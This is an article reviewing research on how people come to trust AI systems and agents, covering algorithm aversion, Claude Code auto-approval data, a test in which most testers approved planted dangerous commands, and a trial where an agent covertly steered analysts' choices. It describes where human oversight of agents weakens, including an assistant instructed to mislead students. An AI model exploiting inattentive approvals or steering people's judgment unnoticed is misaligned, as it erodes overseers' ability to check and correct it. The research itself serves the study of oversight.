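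In theory, projection leads to all-or-nothing decisions. Someone who sees an AI beat people at one kind of task infers that it is more able in general, and so gives it the other kind too. In an experiment testing this, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems, which would get 72% right overall, compared with 66% if the AI did them all.

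At the end, participants chose a policy for 20 more problems. When the researchers presented the AI as a humanlike assistant called Morgan, 34% gave it all 20 problems and 55% chose the best policy. When they presented the same AI as a "black box", the figures were 15% and 73%. So most people learned the pattern from 60 results, but fewer did when the AI seemed human. This sample had only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI every problem, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best policy. The researchers suspected that those participants had misjudged which problems were hard, so they labelled the problems more clearly for the later sample.

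They also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey picks the closest match from a stock of answers that humans have checked, so its typical error is a good answer to a different question. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. For half of them, the useless answers came from misunderstandings that a person might have, such as explaining where in the car to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. The other half saw stranger errors, such as advice on baby food in reply to the same question.

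Other parents had rated both kinds of error as equally useless, but participants who saw the strange errors lowered their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy 80% more than those who saw the more reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. Afterwards, 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Within three weeks, 1.3% had used it, compared with 3.3%, but those shares represent only about six and 15 people.

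A strange error may be less dangerous for an overseer than a plausible one. Anyone can see that baby food is the wrong subject, but a payment to the wrong supplier, with a name similar to the right one's, looks normal. If strange errors reduce trust in an agent more than plausible ones do, overseers will tend to prefer agents whose mistakes are hard to spot.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, had already studied such inferences on a larger scale. They collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 test tasks. Each person estimated whether a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimates. They might reason from one science question to another, but seldom from television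 trivia to arithmetic.

This selectiveness didn't protect them from mistakes. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which positions a group of footballers had swapped, then failed on an almost identical question. Vafa and colleagues show that such mismatches can make a better model do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. If users work out the first model's limits but assume the second can do all of mathematics, they will give the second questions it can't answer, and a larger share of its answers will be wrong.

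The researchers then estimated how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight real AI models. If users handed over any question they thought a model had more than a 50% chance of getting right, GPT-4 scored best. If they required a 99% chance, GPT-4 scored worst, though the models' scores were very close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best). The expectations came from a statistical model of the survey answers, not from observing people use GPT-4.

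Seeing an AI fail at easy tasks may not put people off using it more than seeing it fail at hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and earned 50 cents whenever it drew the right diagram. Those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower what people said they expected from AI, and they lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about it.

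One explanation is that the errors followed a simple pattern. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with unhumanlike weaknesses as long as they can see where those weaknesses are, much as people rely on calculators. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) similarly argues, in economic terms, that the value of an uneven AI depends on whether users can find the areas where it is reliable, as well as on its average quality. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), however, argues that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from task to task are still badly wrong.

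The bids also fit the finding that people learn slowly. A chance at 50 cents is worth about 45 cents with one error in ten, and 25 cents with five. Average bids fell only from 27 cents to 21. People had reasons to bid low, such as doubts about their own ability to instruct the tool, but their bids still fell much less than they should have as the number of errors rose.

### Does one error destroy trust?

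These findings seem to conflict with algorithm aversion, one of the best-known findings about trust in machines, which the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described in 2015. Anthis and colleagues summarise it as people abandoning simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judging them more harshly than they would a human adviser. Biswas and colleagues add that this happens even when the algorithm is better than the alternative, and that trust falls further than Bayes' rule would justify, although participants in their own study reacted too little to errors.

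Part of the conflict comes from comparing people's reactions with different baselines. People can react more harshly to an AI's mistake than to a human's and still react less than Bayes' rule calls for. For example, after a wrong payment, a manager might lower their opinion of a clerk by one point and of an AI agent by three, when the rule calls for six in both cases.

The studies also measure different things. In those on slow learning, people rate a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, while those on aversion measure whether people keep using the tool. A small change in belief can reverse a decision. If the manager thinks the agent gets 72% of difficult invoices right and that they would get 70% right themselves, a three-point drop in their estimate for the agent is enough for them to take the work back.

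High expectations would make a first error matter more. When Dreyfuss and Raux asked people for ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem, 43% of the answers were exactly 100%. Anyone who believes that a machine never errs must give up that belief at the first mistake. Even a manager who expects occasional errors might reasonably react strongly to one. If they believe the agent is right 99% of the time, as they might after seeing it handle 99 invoices correctly and one incorrectly, another error should lower the estimate only to 98%, but it doubles the number of wrong payments they should expect.

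What happens after the error may matter most, because people who stop using a tool no longer see its results and so can't correct a judgment that was too harsh. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer even in rounds they had kept for themselves, so they kept getting evidence about it after a bad start. A manager who takes the invoices back from an agent after one bad week gets no such evidence unless the agent keeps preparing drafts in the background. Having it do so would be a simple precaution, though none of these experiments tests this explanation against the others.

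Apparent aversion can also come from differences between people. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's recommendation. After a recommendation that they probably saw as an obvious mistake, they revised their next estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But people who seldom listened to the AI also saw more of these apparent mistakes. The average shift towards the AI's advice was 3.5 percentage points smaller after an apparent mistake, but only 0.7 points smaller once the researchers allowed for this difference between people.

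People sometimes prefer AI advisers to human ones. In the last of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good history helped the models more than it helped the humans. This may be because people are more patient with chatbots that argue their case well than with earlier algorithms that gave only forecasts.

Errors seem to change more minds than successes. Vafa and colleagues estimated from their survey that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's expectations, compared with 32% for a right answer. This could be rational, because under Bayes' rule an error should lower a high estimate of the AI's accuracy by more than a success raises it.

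### What stays in memory

In almost all of these experiments, people gave their judgment within seconds or minutes of seeing a result. A manager who reviews the agent's permissions in December has to think back over a year, and may remember some invoices much better than others.

The order of successes and failures often matters to people, although it makes no difference under the Beta-Binomial rule. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) showing that people may give too much weight to early evidence (primacy) or to late evidence (recency). Schreiner and colleagues (2024) found that people judging a series of scientific findings often gave the most weight to the last one.

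Recency can matter a lot, even over ten invoices. Suppose the manager starts with an estimate that the agent is right 80% of the time and, after each invoice, moves a fifth of the way towards 100% for a success or towards zero for a failure. If the agent gets eight invoices right and two wrong, its record is 80% in any order, but the manager's estimate ends at 92% if the two errors come first and 62% if they come last.

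According to Biswas and colleagues, studies that measured beliefs about automation trial by trial have found that people give extra weight to recent results. In these studies, people's estimates often hadn't reached the system's true reliability by the end of the experiment. A manager who judges an agent this way will tend to tighten control just after a bad run and relax it just after a good one, even if the agent hasn't changed. The habit makes sense when the seller has recently replaced the underlying model.

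Biswas and colleagues point to experiments in which users' first impressions of an AI system affected what they expected of it and how much they relied on it, though other work found that views develop with use. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people's initial expectations anchored their later experience, and high hopes that a system failed to meet led to lower trust. Overselling an agent may therefore attract users at first but reduce their trust when it falls short.

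People can give too much weight to both early and late results. The first few invoices shape the manager's initial belief, and the last few dominate what they learn afterwards. The hundreds in between would then count least, even though they make up most of the evidence.

According to a related finding in psychology, the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and how it ended, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain overall but ended less painfully.

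If people remember an agent mainly by its worst and most recent episodes, one payment to a fraudster would outweigh hundreds of correct ones, and a smooth last week before a review could make up for months of poor work. This is an extrapolation from research on pain, and none of the experiments described here tests whether overseers remember AI agents this way.

Jones and colleagues came closest to testing memory. At the end of their first experiment, they asked students how often the assistant had said something wrong. On a scale from one to seven, the average answers were 3.0 for the assistant that had been right in the first four conversations, 4.6 for the one that had been right in half of them and 5.6 for the one that had been wrong in all four. So people can roughly recall an error rate over five conversations a few minutes later, when someone has told them the right answer each time.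 The students were much worse at saying why the assistant had been wrong. It had been instructed to mislead them, but they thought an honest mistake was about as likely.

Longer studies exist for older kinds of automation and for planning software. One that Biswas and colleagues cite, *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr and colleagues, 2025), examines logistics experts' long-term collaboration with an AI planning system. Such a system proposes plans in one narrow field, whereas an agent may handle invoices and write to suppliers on the same day. An agent's errors may also surface weeks later, when the person who approved a payment has forgotten the case.

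There is little evidence on agents themselves. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports a study in which people used two commercial AI agents for simple tasks. Participants worked out what the agents could do mainly from how the tasks turned out, and they judged the agents generously even when a task failed. One said that the agent was "worth it in every sense of the word". None had used an agent before, so some of this goodwill may have come from novelty. To learn whether the goodwill lasts, researchers would have to return to the same users after some months, ask how often the agent had succeeded, and compare the answers with a complete log.

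## Do people who work with agents give them freedom on the strength of results?

People who work with agents give them freedom only partly on the strength of results. They allow less when they notice errors, but much of the freedom they grant has other causes, such as a product's default settings or the tedium of approving one action after another. The evidence comes from experiments on people doing realistic work and from companies that run agents, which can see what their users allow each month but not what those users remember.

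Some of the most detailed usage data come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. With full auto-approval, it works without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

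Anthropic thinks both trends arise because experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. The invoice manager would make the same change if they stopped signing each payment but watched the list of payments and halted the run when an odd name appeared.

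The reasons for the interruptions only partly fit this account. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The user was supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, the largest group. The agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much in another 17%, and the user already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input, so they may interrupt more without catching a larger share of the agent's mistakes.

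### Earned trust or habit?

Anthropic describes the slow rise in auto-approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". The agent's results could have produced that trust, but auto-approval could also have risen this way without anyone learning how reliable the agent is.

Everyone started with manual approval by default, so any change of setting could only be towards more freedom. The data don't distinguish a developer who wanted auto-approval from the first day but took a month to find the switch from one who came to trust the agent by using it. Anthropic says that some of the shift may reflect the product's design.

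Another reason is that dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them turn on auto-approval immediately while the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of users with auto-approval on rises from 20% to 40% (20 of 50), even though nobody has changed their mind.

The people who reached 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. They signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the data on 18 February 2026, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. By their later sessions, they could also use newer models. Granting more freedom because the agent has improved is a sensible response to results, but a chart of account age can't distinguish that from growing used to the tool.

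Anthropic's published figures don't connect users' settings to the outcomes of their earlier tasks, so we can't tell from them whether people loosen control in response to results or out of habit. To find out, Anthropic would have to look at what happened just before each user changed the setting. People who respond to results should loosen control after a run of successes and tighten it after a failure, while people acting out of habit would keep loosening it even after failures.

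Data on the company's own staff provide closer evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have relaxed as the agent got better, or a better agent may have given them fewer reasons to step in. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, so the success rate isn't based on verified outcomes.

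Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other firms had built with Claude, and found that people were less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. A person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One might expect the reverse if people gave agents the most freedom where they were most reliable. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to the fact that nobody can approve hundreds of steps one at a time. It also suspects that complex tasks come more often from experienced users.

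Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Because it rose smoothly, without jumping at each new model release, Anthropic infers that better model capability wasn't the only cause and that existing models could already have done more.

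Anthropic also points to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with its own figures, because METR measures how long the task would take a human, and an agent may finish it much faster. An even chance of success is also far too low for most unsupervised work, such as paying invoices. Agents may well be able to handle more freedom than people give them on some tasks, but we can't tell how much more from the length of a turn, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people letting its agent do more.

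These patterns may also be specific to programming, which accounted for nearly half of the actions Anthropic examined. A developer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. People in those fields may therefore be slower to trust an agent, or may have to trust it on less evidence.

### What happens after fifty approvals

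In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans for individuals and teams. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Because auto mode is now the default, later auto-approval figures will be even weaker evidence of users' trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by arguing that many people had stopped reading the permission prompts.

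Users approved 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence that they were inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% if only one command in a hundred deserved a refusal. It looks more suspicious because the same population of users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to say no when the agent asked about the direction of the work.

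However, a plan arrives at a natural pause and concerns what the user wants, so the user may reject it as a matter of taste even if it contains no errors. A command arrives in the middle of the work and usually follows from something the user has already accepted. Even if people reject plans often, they may not be rejecting the bad ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people's trust in a plan hardly depended on whether it would work.

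Anthropic therefore tested the attention of users directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked with the agent in a specially built environment, and once in each session the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The system never ran the command, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

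The refusal rate also fell as the testers saw more prompts. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By then, they were refusing dangerous commands almost as rarely as Claude Code's users refuse ordinary prompts in daily use, which is 3% of the time.

Psychologists call this kind of decline habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Habituation is hard to separate from learning, because each harmless prompt is evidence that the next one will be harmless too. Under the Beta-Binomial rule, someone who starts with the flat prior and sees 50 safe commands should put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 in 52, or about 2%.

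A developer may correctly learn from experience that most of an agent's commands are safe, but that alone doesn't justify approving them without reading. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read a command, and a dangerous one would destroy a full day's work, or 28,800 seconds. If 1 in 52 commands were dangerous, approving them unread would lose an average of about nine minutes of work per command. Reading would stop being worthwhile only if fewer than one command in 2,880 were that harmful.

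The test setting makes the exact figures uncertain. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose files are at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster all along. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. Still, 86% is a very high approval rate for commands that Anthropic had chosen because they were clearly dangerous.

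Many users had already reduced the number of permission prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a direct command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

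Someone who writes such a rule is delegating, but may not realise how much. The invoice manager could similarly tick a box marked "don't ask again for this supplier" to let routine bills through, and later find that it also covered changes to the supplier's bank details.

### Whose decision is it?

People who read everything an agent proposes may still leave the decision to it. In many tasks, competent people can reasonably disagree about what to do, so no one can mark the agent's suggestion right or wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that in such cases the agent does the work and offers advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

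Usage data seem to support the assumption. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject also got more work out of each instruction. However, a log can record that a person made a choice without recording what led to it.

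Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment changes. Each worked with Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised farms' productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, puts the cooperative's threshold at a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%.

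The analysts faced four choices, each between two defensible options, such as which measure of productivity or which statistical method to use. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent was also under instructions not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

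On the four analytical choices, the participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% against 14%). Because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, regardless of merit, this difference measures the agent's influence.

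KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and that in 39% of them the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants probably had no opinion to give up at that point. But when participants did have an opinion and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

The agent had less influence over the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favored it, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the agent had no effect. The researchers also could not show that the agent led people to make recommendations that contradicted their own estimates. That effect was 23 points, but it was even less certain.

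But the agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the analysis. In an exploratory calculation, the sides the coin had picked for the analytical choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. With 50 participants, that gap is about ten people, so the result needs repeating. It is plausible, though, because someone who has accepted the agent's measure and method has an estimate shaped by both, and may need no further persuasion.

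When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, while 77% repeated its arguments, some almost word for word. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who reads such a justification therefore can't tell whether the analyst reached the conclusion independently. The participants may still have been aware of the agent's influence, since they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and a person who finds an argument convincing can fairly give it as their reason without saying who made it.

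The analysts were right to think that the agent was good at the work, so following it was generally reasonable. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median analysis took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the agent's skill at avoiding such flaws isn't a reason to adopt its preference between two sound methods. Experience, self-rated expertise and lower trust in AI didn't reliably protect people from its influence.

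The trial was limited to a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the field. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The most important limit is that they had told the agent to take sides. But in a separate check, an agent without such instructions wasn't neutral either, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams use the same agent and reach the same conclusion, their agreement may therefore be little more informative than one team's opinion.

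### High trust with checking

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports that many people who trusted an AI still intended to check its work. The 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, each watched seven short videos and answered a question about the order of events. They then inspected an answer they believed came from an AI, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said whether they would reject its help in summarising a similar video, use it but check the result, or delegate fully.

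| Trust after seeing the answer | Reject | Use, but check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (very low) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 (very high) | 0 | 37 | 27 |

When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose an option that gave the AI more freedom were about 15 times higher. But even at the highest level of trust, 37 of 64 choices were to use the AI and check its work. Lee and See described the same gap between attitude and conduct. Checking an AI you trust can be sensible, just as an accountant can think highly of a colleague and still reconcile their figures.

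Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even at the same level of trust. Each further task raised the odds of their giving the agent more freedom by an estimated 22%, which would make the odds about three times as high by the seventh task as at the first. The plausible range for each task is 2% to 45%, so the true effect could be much smaller. Chiatti and colleagues can't say whether learning, tiredness or habit was responsible, but something other than reported trust seems to have led people to give up some control within about 15 minutes.

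Both results and presentation seemed to matter. People whose AI gave answers with planted mistakes were less willing to delegate. People who saw an interactive diagram of the objects and actions in the video alongside the written answer were far more willing. The diagram could have helped them check the answer, or it could just have made the system look thorough. The size of both effects is very uncertain, because only 13 people were in the groups with planted mistakes and the researchers did not assign people to groups purely at random.

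These were also intentions about a future task. When people actually choose whether to delegate, differences between individuals can matter more than the task. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, had 73 students carry out 16 jobs on a website's management system. Two groups could do each job themselves or ask an AI assistant to do it. They were about as willing to hand over risky jobs, such as deleting a user, as harmless ones, such as looking one up. About half of the variation in how much people used the assistant came from stable differences between individuals.

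This seems to contradict the finding by Pochampally and colleagues that students wanted much more control over an email to a professor than over a file search. The stakes may explain part of the difference. Deleting a post from a test website had no consequences for the students, while a badly judged email might embarrass the sender. Also, one study measured what people did and the other measured what they said they wanted.

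Pochampally and colleagues also found a reason for withholding freedom that is unrelated to mistakes. Students were unhappy when the agent acted without first showing them what it planned to do, even when they rated the result a success. The researchers call this "delegation regret". Similarly, a correct payment can annoy a manager who wanted to hold it back until the next month. Counting that payment as a success would accurately record the agent's performance, but it would not show whether the manager wants the agent to pay without asking.

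People can also use agents well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 expert quiz players with 16 AI agents in 24 competitive matches. The players decided 387 times whether to hand a question to an agent before seeing its answer, and 1,440 times whether to accept an answer an agent had suggested. The teams did better than either the humans or the agents alone. Players passed up a correct suggestion in only 3.7% of opportunities, and a wrong one misled them in 1.5%.

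These players had advantages that most overseers lack. They were experts in the task, wanted to win, and were answering questions with definite answers. They still had trouble telling who was right when they and the AI disagreed, because the model's stated confidence was almost no help. An agent's agreement can also make a mistaken person harder to correct. Gor and colleagues report that under-reliance rose to 60.7% when an AI suggestion matched a player's own wrong first answer, which they attribute to confirmation bias.

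### More work done, or better work?

Even people who judge an agent by its results may look at the wrong ones. The easiest result to see is that the work is finished, but in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), completion was a poor guide to quality. The researchers gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists 30 minutes with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. A large American software company had used the task in hiring.

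The task contained a trap, which the instructions pointed out. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in. Without guidance, the agent would typically build the stand-in from the same information it then used to make predictions. It might, for example, label everyone who works late and has few meetings as likely to leave, and then "predict" departures from late work and few meetings. The model scores above 90% because it is recovering the agent's own definition, and it provides no information about who actually leaves.

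Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 fell into this trap. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce an invalid solution. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, but they finished less of the task. A manager who compared only how complete the submissions were would have given more freedom to the people whose work was more likely to be invalid.

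Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident, more engaged and less burdened, but independent scores of their work were no higher. How willing people said they were to delegate beforehand was also only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Ma and colleagues present these findings as ideas to test in larger studies, which is right for a sample of 20. The half-hour limit probably also made it harder to both finish the work and understand it than it would be over a normal working week.

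Even experienced people can misjudge whether an AI tool has helped them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower.

The trial that found the slowdown used tools from early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported that developers were probably working faster with AI than without it, but it couldn't measure the gain reliably because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some tasks out of the experiment. The mistake made by the developers in the original trial is still instructive. They had far more experience of the work than most people who oversee agents, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had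 slowed them down.

Reduced effort may be one reason. In the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, people with the AI assistant clicked, scrolled and moved between pages much less, but took about as long to finish. An hour spent waiting for an agent and reading its output may feel shorter than an hour of typing.

Firms can replace such impressions with records, but what they record matters. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and a year later its records show twice as many code changes, with no rise in the share later reversed. That would be better evidence than a feeling of speed, because it includes a sign of failure as well as a count of work. But the records could still miss faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people who must review twice as many changes may notice fewer faults in each. The developers' use of AI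 would also be weak evidence that they trusted it, since the firm had told them to use it.

The firm could also check whether the extra code led to more releases and more downloads. If it had doubled its code changes but released only 20% more software, each release would have taken about two-thirds more changes than before. Some of the extra code might have improved the products in ways that the number of releases doesn't reflect. But if downloads had not risen, and the firm gave its coding agents more freedom because code changes had doubled, it would be rewarding them for work its customers had hardly noticed.

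## Do people use a performance record when they are shown one?

Keeping a good record of an agent's work helps a firm only if the people overseeing the agent act differently after reading it. Researchers have tested this by showing people an AI's accuracy figures and counting how often they follow its answers or hand it the task. Nearly all of these studies use AI that makes predictions, so applying their findings to agents that take actions involves some guesswork.

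### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) is an early and careful test of whether people use a performance record. Participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, they guessed, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy, and told each of the others that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases. All 1,994 people in the first experiment saw the same predictions, so the only difference in what they saw of the model was its stated accuracy.

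The researchers counted how often participants switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. They call this trust, but Lee and See would call it reliance. After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before that screen, the stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching (η² = 0.061, where η² is the variation between groups divided by the total variation). People told 90% or 95% switched more often, but those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those told nothing. After the screen, the stated figure accounted for only 1.4%. Because η² is based on squared differences, this drop means the differences between groups shrank by about half. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect.

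People should hardly have changed their minds if the new cases were like the earlier ones. The researchers had measured the model's accuracy on 500 speed daters, while participants had seen only 20 dates. Under the Beta-Binomial rule with a flat prior, a model that gets 450 of 500 cases right has an expected accuracy of 89.8%, and getting 16 of the next 20 right lowers this only to 89.5%. But participants knew only that the first set was large, and they may have suspected that the new cases were different. Yin and colleagues think this suspicion is often sensible because real cases can differ from test data, but they also warn that a few cases are a poor guide to a model's usual accuracy.

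A second experiment, with 757 people, widened the gap between stated and observed accuracy. Some participants were told that the model was 60% or 90% accurate and then saw it get only 55% of cases right. After that, the stated figure had no detectable effect. People told 90% had good reason to discount the figure, since a model that accurate would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 tries. The stated figure still mattered among people who saw the model get everything right. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected reliance whatever the stated figure was.

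People seem to have compared the model with themselves more than with its stated accuracy. In the first experiment, every group agreed with the model more often after the feedback screen, even people who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model, so nearly everyone had learned that it was better than they were. The one exception was in the second experiment, where people who had been told the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% did not rely on it more, even if their own score was lower.

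Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task and added a confidence score to each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy generally affected reliance more than these scores did, and observed accuracy had an especially large effect. They suggest that people may rely too much on accuracy observed over a small number of trials. A seller's accuracy figure is therefore likely to matter most when a customer first uses an agent. After a few weeks, the customer's own results may outweigh it, even if there are too few of them to justify this.

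### Why people keep tasks an AI does better

People often overrule an AI even when they know it is more accurate than they are. In the first speed-dating experiment, no group switched to the model's answer in more than about 60% of disagreements, even after the feedback screen. There were only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the model disagreed, one of them had to be right, and the more accurate one was right more often. Suppose the model gets 16 of 20 dates right, the participant gets 12, and they disagree on eight. The model must be right on six of those eight, so a participant who can't tell which six would do best to switch every time.

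In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people judged loan applications, hotel reviews that might be fake, and skin images that might show cancer. In each of 30 rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate the whole decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw accuracy labels, which identified two-thirds of the bad systems, and a group of 30 saw a second label that identified the rest.

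The accuracy labels did not detectably change how often people delegated, but helped them choose better systems. When three of the ten systems were bad, people with accuracy labels earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions than people without them, or roughly one extra correct answer. With six bad systems, the gain was about 24 coins, and with nine there was no clear gain. Without labels, people's estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over 30 rounds, even though they learned after each one whether their choice had been right.

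People with both labels could find a 90% accurate system every time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. An accuracy record may therefore do more to help people choose between agents than to persuade them to use one.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which people's reliance on an AI depends on how often they think the AI is right, how often they think they are right themselves, and what is at stake. A record of the AI's work directly informs only the first of these. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to an AI's predictions, and attributes this more to people overestimating their own judgment than to their underestimating the AI.

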